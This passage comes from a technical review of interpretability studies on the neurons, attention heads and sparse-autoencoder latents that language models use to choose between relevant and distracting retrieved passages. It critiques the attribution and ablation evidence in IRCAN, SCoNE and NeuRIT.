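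The first stage adds about two points when the second follows it, but lowers accuracy when used alone. It trains only irrelevant neurons, but the gain may not depend on that choice. Teaching the model to abstain might help as much if the first stage trained other neurons, and no version checks this by training 100 random neurons in the first stage while keeping the usual layers in the second.

It is also unclear whether the model learned to abstain. On questions where the retrieved passages lacked the answer, accuracy rose from 20.43% to 25.76% on Natural Questions, and by about three points on HotpotQA and SciQ. A model that abstained on these questions would score close to zero. The higher accuracy means that the model gave more correct answers that were not in the passages, though Lee and colleagues take it as a sign that the model filters out noise. They do not report how often the model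 abstained or answered wrongly.

### Did mining the neurons find the right layers?

The strongest evidence that mining matters is the comparison with random layers. Lee and colleagues drew 230 random neurons, took the three layers containing the most of them, and ran the same two stages. Average accuracy was 4.7 points lower than NeuRIT's. But they report only one such result, and there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32. Some of these include very early layers, where large changes may disrupt everything that follows. The random version also appears to use random neurons in the first stage, so it differs from NeuRIT in both the neurons and the layers.

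In Llama-3-8B, mining selects layers 29 to 31, which are the last three if the count starts at 0. A researcher could have chosen these without computing any attribution scores, because retraining only the last few layers is a common shortcut. Lee and colleagues do not report training the last three layers as a baseline. Without this comparison, NeuRIT's advantage over random layers could come just from training near the output.

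Other models would allow a better test. The irrelevant neurons are most concentrated around layers 32 and 33 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B, and many are in layers 8 to 13 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. If mining selects layers other than the last three in these models, and training those layers works better than training the last three, that would be good evidence for the method. If training the last three works equally well, mining adds nothing to this part of the method. NeuRIT raised average accuracy in both models, by 2.6 and 5.7 points, but Lee and colleagues compared layer choices only in Llama-3-8B.

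The gain also depends heavily on the quality of the summaries. In a separate comparison on five datasets, the average rose from 63.47% to 68.27% with summaries by GPT-4.1-mini, but only to 64.91% with those by Qwen2.5-72B.

### Localization and the best place to edit

Researchers have long edited parts of a model to test whether they found the right ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined whether this makes sense for stored facts (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023), using 652 of them from GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

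They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer completes the sentence correctly. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Next, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer.

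The tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. One reason is that the editing method, ROME, scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points even with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in others.

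NeuRIT's ablations are consistent with this. Hase and colleagues found that editing works much better in some layers than in others, but that locating a particular fact does not show which layers those are. Similarly, training the last layers of Llama-3 may be a good way to teach it to use passages, whether or not those layers are where it tells relevant passages from distractors.

Hase and colleagues also point out that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger. Researchers could easily test this for IRCAN and SCoNE by amplifying groups of five neurons from many parts of the ranking and plotting the gain in accuracy against the attribution score. Comparing only the top few neurons with random ones, almost all of which have scores near zero, leaves the ranking in between mostly untested.

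### When random locations work too

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed that comparisons with random locations can also mislead. They studied a method that makes Alpaca-7B's answers more truthful by shifting the output of 16 attention heads. These were the heads, out of 1,024, whose activations let classifiers best separate true from false answers. With the method's usual shift, the selected heads did far better than 16 random sets of heads, which often had no noticeable effect.

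Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets were often as good as the selected ones, and both came close to editing all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough on their own. The original difference came from the simple edit, which suited the selected heads because the same activation statistics had determined both the heads and the shift.

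The same objection applies to IRCAN and SCoNE, because multiplying weights by a constant is also a simple edit. It can only strengthen what a neuron already does, and the attribution score is higher for neurons that already push towards the right answer. A random neuron might work just as well with a different value vector. To test this, researchers could train the value vectors of five selected neurons and five random ones on the same data. The result may differ from the one for attention heads, since each head outputs 128 numbers and a neuron outputs only one. NeuRIT's neuron-only version suggests that training a few neurons may achieve little even when they are selected by attribution.

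Studies of unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, have found similar results. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025; a different Lee from NeuRIT's) concluded in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters. Changing randomly selected regions worked equally well in their experiments, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field.

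### Evidence that the right location can help

Other results show that localization can still be valuable. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of localization method made a large difference to unlearning and editing. Its first version (2024) compared components that look up facts with sets of the same size chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random. Of these methods, attribution patching is closest to IRCAN's score. It measures a component's effect on the output without identifying what the component does.

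Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models to memorise invented people's details while allowing those details to change only certain weights, so the true location was known. They then applied unlearning methods and measured whether these changed the same weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method made the model forget successfully but scored only 0.515.

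A simple method given the right weights scored 0.915. It removed slightly more of the knowledge, and fewer email addresses came back after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best ordinary method resisted further training equally well. Boglioni and colleagues had put the knowledge in known places, whereas a model's processing of passages may be much more spread out. Still, their results show that an edit can succeed in the wrong place and that editing the right place can make the effect last longer.

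Tests on new kinds of prompt can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary accuracy. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), models edited to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English also gave "English" when asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A similar test of IRCAN would be to ask the model for a proverb that does *not* end in "returned". If amplifying the neurons still made "returned" more likely, they would be promoting a word from the prompt instead of helping the model follow its instructions.

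### What a gain establishes

The gains from IRCAN and SCoNE show that multiplying these neurons' weights improves many answers, and that doing the same to most other neurons does not. This is a success for the attribution scores, and may be enough for someone who only wants a more accurate model, if the side effects are acceptable. NeuRIT's gain shows that its training works, but provides little evidence about the individual neurons.

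These gains don't show how much the unedited model relies on the neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the right answer's logit by 0.1 relative to that of the distractor's answer. Removing the neuron would change only answers where the right one leads by less than 0.1. If later layers respond in proportion, multiplying its output by 7 adds another 0.6, which corrects every answer where the right one trails by less than 0.6. Amplifying a neuron can therefore correct many answers even if the neuron normally has little influence on them.

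## What attribution does not show about mechanism

Calling a neuron "context-aware" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | In the film example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron affects the answer | Changing its activation changes the probability of "Honeysuckle Rose" | An intervention on the neuron in the unedited model |
| The neuron responds to relevance | Its activation depends on which passage answers the question | Prompts in which the same passages swap roles |
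| The neuron helps to tell relevant text from distracting text | It makes later parts of the model use one passage instead of the other | An intervention that changes which passage the model uses, and a check that the model had not already chosen |

The first two claims can hold without the third. Suppose attention heads select the passage about *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a neuron near the end of the model then responds to their output by making the title even more probable. The neuron affects the answer and its activation depends on relevance, but it does not select the passage.

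Researchers could check this by examining the vector that enters the neuron's layer. If it already favours the right title, the neuron can at most strengthen that choice. They could also copy in the neuron's activation from a prompt on another subject, where a different passage is relevant. A neuron that writes a particular title would make that title more likely as the answer. A neuron that signals "use the second passage" would make the model give whatever answer the second passage contains. This test works only if the model marks passages by position. A single neuron may also be too weak to show the effect, so it makes sense to copy groups of neurons as well.

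Most of the evidence in the three central studies concerns the first claim. SCoNE's activation test bears on the second, and none of the studies' experiments tests the third. The crossed ablation test described earlier would show whether a group of neurons matters differently for relevant and distracting passages, but not where in the model the choice takes place.

### Choosing a passage and writing the answer

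The three studies probably scored neurons at the last position of the prompt, but the selection between passages could happen in several places. Attention heads could draw mainly on the relevant passage. Neurons at the passages' own tokens could mark each passage as relevant or distracting before any head reads from it. Or the heads could bring both film titles to the last position, where neurons suppress the wrong one. Scores from the last position would identify the neurons responsible for the selection only in this last case. Otherwise, they would mostly identify neurons that help produce the output after the selection has happened.

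There is good evidence that attention heads retrieve much of the information a model uses to answer questions. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) scored the heads of three models with AttnLRP, which passes an output's logit backwards through the network and divides it among the components that contributed. They compared the heads' scores on questions the model answered from a false context with their scores on questions it answered correctly from memory, without any context. They called the 100 heads that contributed most to the first kind of answer relative to the second "in-context heads", and the 100 that contributed most to the second relative to the first "parametric heads".

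In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads of the type the task was expected to need lowered recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting. Removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Removing random heads had little effect. The researchers selected the heads on one dataset, and the effect carried over to another.

Removing in-context heads also hurt answers to questions without any context. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by splitting these heads into "task heads", whose contribution comes from the tokens of the question, and "retrieval heads", whose contribution comes from the tokens of the answer in the passage. Task heads process the question and contribute most in the middle layers, while retrieval heads copy the answer and contribute most in later ones. A neuron that scores highly when the context is added could also be responding to either the question or the answer in the passage, and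 none of the neuron studies separates the two.

They then tested the groups directly. When they copied the task heads' outputs from a prompt with a question into one without, Llama-3.1-8B answered the missing question 95% of the time, compared with 18% for random heads. For the retrieval heads, they hid the title of a famous poem in an unrelated biography and raised the heads' attention to it. The model produced the title 93% of the time, compared with 16% for random heads. The title is irrelevant to the biography, so these heads copy whatever they attend to. A separate step determines what they attend to, and the study does not locate it. Its main tests use a single context per question, so the model never has to choose between a gold passage and a distractor.

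*Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined four retrieval heads, in layers 16, 20, 24 and 26 of Llama-3.1-8B. Three of SCoNE's five neurons are in layers 27 and 30 of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. If that model's retrieval heads are in similar layers, these three neurons come after all four heads and could be writing an answer that the heads have already delivered. The other two neurons, in layers 13 and 21, would come early enough to influence at least some of the heads, so they are better candidates for a role in the choice of context.

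Some other methods also give higher scores to components that write the answer. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds the sentence whose removal changes the model's response most. It then converts the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer directly into token probabilities, with and without that sentence, and measures the difference. A component could score close to zero if it marks a passage as relevant in a form that only later layers can use, because its output does not yet correspond to any word of the answer.

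### The heads behind contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues call a model's tendency to favour tokens that have appeared in the prompt "contextual entrainment". To find the heads through which a distracting context has this effect, they gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads a switch and trained all the switches together. The training rewarded a large gap between the logits of the correct and the distracting token, and penalised every head it used. Training the switches together can also find heads that substitute for one another.

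The method selected 36 heads for questions about capital cities. The table shows their effect on test questions not used in training, where the context is a sentence about another country's capital.

| | Intact, no context | Intact, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct minus distracting logit | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

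With the 36 heads switched off, the distracting token falls most of the way back to its rank without context, but the logit gap ends up larger than in the intact model without context. The training rewarded a large gap rather than a return to normal, so some of the heads may do more than carry the distraction. Switching them off lowered accuracy on spelling correction and translation from examples by only 0.2% to 3%, so the damage to other tasks seems small.

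The method selected between 30 and 110 heads for each of 15 types of question, and the sets only partly overlapped. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a task. If so, neurons that recur across hundreds of varied questions are harder to interpret. They may come after the heads, where many different computations lead to the same kind of output. They would then recur because they help produce answers rather than because they separate relevant passages from distracting ones.

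The contexts in these tests never contained the answer, so we don't know whether the same heads also carry useful evidence. Heads that favour any word from the prompt probably do. Running the search on prompts with both a gold passage and a distractor would show whether any heads can be switched off to remove the distractor's influence without also removing the gold passage's.

### Neurons in different layers of different models

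If NeuRIT's groups correspond to stages of processing, the stages should come in a similar order in different models. Lee and colleagues describe the patterns as aligned across models in their main text, but their appendix notes that the locations vary. These are the layers where each group is most concentrated:

| Model | Layers in total | Relevant neurons | Irrelevant neurons | Shared neurons |
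|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | around 15 | 29–31 | 29–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16–17, 29–31 | 15–18, 20, 29–31 | 29–31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 28–31, 36–38, 40–47 | 32–33 | 28–31, 43–47 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 36, 39, with some in 10–22 | 8–13, 36–38 | 30–33, 36–39 |

In Llama-3-8B, the relevant neurons are in the middle layers and the irrelevant ones are near the end. The pattern is nearly reversed in LLaMA-2-13B, with many irrelevant neurons in the first third of the layers and relevant neurons concentrated in the last few. In Mistral-7B, the two groups are in mostly the same layers.

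The differences in depth between models count against reading Llama-3-8B's pattern as a general sequence in which a model first processes relevant text and then filters out irrelevant text. They do not refute the idea of separate neurons for relevant and irrelevant passages, because models can do the same thing at different depths. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the groups are small. In Llama-3-8B, the shared group has only 30 neurons and the other two have 100 each. Repeating the mining with new questions would show how much the peaks move within one model.

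Shared neurons are the most consistently located group, always mainly in the second half of the model and often near the end. This may be because many of them help to write YES or NO, which every mining prompt requires. Replacing the labels with two other words would test this, because neurons tied to the old labels should lose their high scores.

### Neurons that regulate copying

A neuron could also change how much a model copies from its context without carrying any information about whether the context is relevant. The best-known candidates are "entropy neurons". They change the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, but leave the ranking of those tokens mostly the same.

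These neurons can do this because their value vectors point mainly in directions that have almost no effect in the final conversion to logits. Before that conversion, the model divides its vector by the vector's size. A neuron that adds a large amount in one of these directions makes the vector bigger, so the division shrinks the vector's other components and, with them, the differences between logits. The model becomes less certain, but its ranking of tokens hardly changes.

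Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying. Using only the model's weights, they selected neurons in the last layer by how little the value vector distinguishes between tokens and how much of it lies in the ignored directions. This gave 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 and about 10 in Llama-3-8B. The prompts stated something false and then repeated its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They set the neurons to their average activations and recorded whether the answer came from the context, from memory or from neither. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons.

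The percentages below are the shares of answers from memory, or from neither source, that switched to the context:

| Model | Memory to context | Same, random neurons | Neither to context | Same, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

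Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, but the effect is small. Removing these neurons changed the source of at most 1% of answers in any model. In three of the five models, it moved fewer answers from memory to context than removing random neurons did. Most of the answers that changed had previously matched neither memory nor context, though some of these may have come from memory. For example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of Harney County with "Burns", the county seat, but this answer was counted as matching neither because the recorded answer from memory was "Oregon".

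The result also depends on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the neurons' activations with their average changed the source of 0.5% of answers, while replacing them with a value three standard deviations above the average changed the source of 99.5%. The larger effect probably comes more from pushing the model into an abnormal state than from what the neurons usually do.

Every context in this study is false, and none competes with a relevant passage. The study therefore cannot show that context-aware neurons are really regulators of copying, but it makes the possibility worth testing. A neuron that only regulates confidence could pass SCoNE's selection rule. Suppose there are two possible answers and the neuron halves all logits. If the right answer's logit is 2 higher than the other's, its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the neuron scores about −0.15. If it is 2 lower,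 the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.27, and the neuron scores about 0.15. The neuron's score varies a lot between questions, although it halves the logits on all of them, whatever the passage says.

Pure rescaling cannot explain SCoNE's gains. If a model always picks the most probable token, shrinking or stretching all logits equally leaves the answer the same. Also, none of SCoNE's five neurons is in the last layer, where entropy neurons have the most direct effect. A looser version of the account, in which the neurons make the model copy more from any context, is harder to rule out and would fit SCoNE's large gain on MemoTrap. For neurons in the last layer, including any of NeuRIT's in layer 31 of Llama-3-8B, researchers could compute the two measures from the weights in minutes.

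### Neurons with several functions

A neuron that helps a model process relevant passages can also do many unrelated things. A model must represent far more topics, names and grammatical patterns than it has neurons in a layer, so it may spread each of them over many neurons and use each neuron for several. If so, the label "context-aware" would describe only what the neuron did on the mining questions. Lee and colleagues accept this when they explain why their two sets of candidates overlap heavily.

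Sparse autoencoders are a popular alternative to studying individual neurons. An autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to reproduce a model's internal vector x by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec,

where σ is a nonlinear function that keeps most entries at zero, and x̂ should be close to x. Each entry of f(x), called a latent, has its own direction, which is a column of W_dec. The hope is that a latent corresponds to one recognisable thing even where a neuron does not.

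Xin and colleagues used autoencoders with eight latents for each number in the model's vector, or 32,768 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 500 prompts for each of several behaviours, such as answering from the passage, answering from memory and refusing to answer. For each latent, they compared how often it was active at the last token under two opposite behaviours. They then took the latents with the largest differences and added a multiple of each latent's direction to the model's vector.

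Some latents made the model follow the context almost 100% of the time. They also worked in the instruction-tuned version of the model, and latents that controlled refusal still worked about 80% of the time or more with up to five documents. Random latents did much worse.

Steering with latents that pushed the model to follow its context also made the four retrieval heads attend more to the document and less to "Unknown", the prompt's specified reply for refusing. Latents that caused refusals had the opposite effect. Many of the effective latents were in layers 5 to 15, before all four heads. This is closer to evidence about the choice itself than anything in the neuron studies, because it shows that a direction in an earlier layer can change what later heads attend to.

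Following the context is still different from recognising a relevant passage. One of the paper's examples asks which company used Saint Helena as an important port. The retrieved passage does not answer this, but mentions aid from the British government. The model first gave the correct answer, "East India Company", from memory. After steering, it answered "British government", so the latent made the model use a passage that did not contain the answer.

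Changing the wording of a prompt separated latents that control a decision from those that only promote a word. Xin and colleagues changed the refusal reply in the prompt from "Unknown" to "NULL" and repeated the steering with latents that had worked more than 90% of the time. Latents from layers up to 19 still caused many refusals, but the success rate of later ones fell to about zero because they mainly promoted the word "unknown". NeuRIT's neurons could be tested in the same way with new labels, and this result gives reason to expect that many neurons near the end of a model would fail the test.

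The latents of a sparse autoencoder belong to a separately trained network, so another training run may divide the same vector differently, and the reconstruction is never exact. Neurons are part of the model itself, and the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Vast and colleagues limited their attribution to feed-forward neurons and attention patterns partly because the individual coordinates of these are more likely to mean something than those of most other vectors in a transformer.

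Arora and colleagues make the strongest case for analyzing neurons. They found circuits for verb agreement with only about 200 neurons, and circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from autoencoder latents. This weakens the argument that researchers need autoencoders to find small mechanisms, but it does not show that each neuron has a single function, since the same neuron can belong to a small circuit for verbs and another for dates. No one has yet found such a circuit for choosing between retrieved passages.

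### The critique of knowledge neurons

IRCAN took its search method from work on knowledge neurons, so criticism of that work is relevant to IRCAN too. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of search to grammatical agreement, as in "this book" and "these books". They found neurons whose suppression changed word probabilities much as it does for facts. Few people would say that a neuron "knows" grammatical number in the way it supposedly knows the capital of Ireland. The method seems to find neurons that help produce a particular word, whatever the reason for producing it.

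They also found that editing the neurons often changed probabilities without changing the model's most likely answer. They concluded that feed-forward weights store patterns that help express facts, and that explaining how a model recalls a fact also requires looking at attention and how the layers interact.

If a search for neurons that raise the probability of a word finds some for facts and for grammar, it will presumably also find some for retrieved passages. Finding them is therefore weak evidence that the model has neurons specialised in context. As a control, researchers could replace the passages with an instruction that also changes the answer but provides no evidence, such as "answer in Spanish", and repeat the search. If the same neurons ranked highest, "context-aware" would be too specific a name for them.

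### How far the impossibility theorems reach

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorems cover attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients, and assume that the model could be any function in a rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, a feature's score can be no better than random guessing at answering some common questions, such as whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output.

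Neurons with the same attribution score can affect the answer differently. Suppose that, in two models, adding the passages moves a neuron's activation from 0.5 to 3 and raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.3. In the first model, the probability rises steadily with the activation. In the second, it climbs to 0.5 when the activation reaches 2, then falls back to 0.3. The neuron scores 0.1 in both, but a further small increase in its activation would raise the answer's probability in the first model and lower it in the second.

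The theorems are about input features. The same reasoning applies to neurons if one treats their activations as inputs to the rest of the network, as IRCAN and its successors do. What the theorems rule out then depends on what a researcher wants to learn from the score:

- They do not affect the claim that resetting one neuron to its baseline would change the output by a certain amount, provided the researcher moved only that neuron. The score is equal to that change.
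- They do affect predictions about amplification. Multiplying an activation of 3 by 7 takes it to 21, far outside the range that the score covers, so a positive score alone does not guarantee that amplifying the neuron helps.
- They do not address relevance or mechanism at all. Even a perfect account of how the output depends on a neuron would leave open what makes the neuron active.

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues describe what can happen in some models within a large class. A particular trained model may behave much more regularly, and SCoNE's comparison with random neurons shows that neurons with positive scores are often worth amplifying. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For neurons, this means making the intended change to a sample of them and measuring the effect, instead of inferring it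 from the scores.

### What other methods add to attribution

The most thorough study to combine methods is by Vast and colleagues (2026), who examined models that rank passages instead of answering questions. They applied attribution, ablation, analysis of attention patterns and the information bottleneck to two sizes of MonoBERT and the smaller MiniLM. The information bottleneck learns masks that block as much attention as possible while keeping the predictions the same. With these masks, ranking quality (nDCG@10) fell by at most 0.03 on any of ten datasets, and no difference was statistically significant.

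Attribution identified important heads and neurons but did not show what they did. The researchers traced the sequence of processing by splitting the scores by part of the input and comparing them with the masks. In the early and middle layers, the query and the passage exchange information. Later, information about relevance collects at the query's tokens, and it reaches the special token from which the model makes its prediction only near the end.

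Applying MonoBERT-large's final classifier to that token after each of the model's 24 layers gave about the same result for relevant and irrelevant passages until layer 18. The difference appeared after layer 7 in MiniLM and around layer 3 in MonoBERT-base, both of which have 12 layers. A study that scored neurons only at this token in MonoBERT-large would therefore miss most of the process that distinguishes the passages. Language models that generate answers may work differently, but the last position of a prompt plays a similar role in them.

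Vast and colleagues then used attention analysis to find out what some of the important heads do. They measured how strongly each head links words of the query to words of the passage, and compared relevant passages with others. Some heads, mostly in earlier layers, link identical words, while others, in later layers, link different words with related meanings. Of the ten heads with the highest attribution scores, six in MiniLM, four in MonoBERT-base and five in MonoBERT-large showed a matching pattern. Eight of MiniLM's ten were also among the matching heads that another group had found by intervention. This is good evidence that attribution can find components with a real role, though about half of the top heads across the three models remain unexplained.

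The choice of comparison passages changed which heads seemed to detect relevance. Two heads in MonoBERT-large stood out when the irrelevant passages were random, but not when they came from a keyword search and shared many words with the query. These heads apparently respond more to shared words than to relevance. In MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, the change of passages affected the most distinctive heads less. NeuRIT's zero-score passages resemble the random passages, so its neurons could also be responding more to shared words than to relevance.

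MiniLM may also work in an unexpected way, by treating a passage as relevant unless it detects signs that it is not. Vast and colleagues blocked all attention except that of the special token to itself, then raised this weight from 0 to 1 for a query and an unrelated passage. The relevance MiniLM predicted rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. A version trained on harder examples predicted "relevant" at every weight. Some of MiniLM's heads also link the query and the passage more strongly when the passage is not relevant, and these heads do not link identical words. MonoBERT-large showed neither pattern.

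The evidence for this is only suggestive. The masking experiment used a single pair of texts and put the models in states that never occur in normal use, and the researchers say only that MiniLM "may" rely on signals of non-relevance. But attribution alone could not have raised this possibility, because its target was the difference between the scores of a relevant and a non-relevant passage. A neuron gets a positive attribution whether it raises the relevant passage's score or lowers the other passage's score, since both widen the difference.
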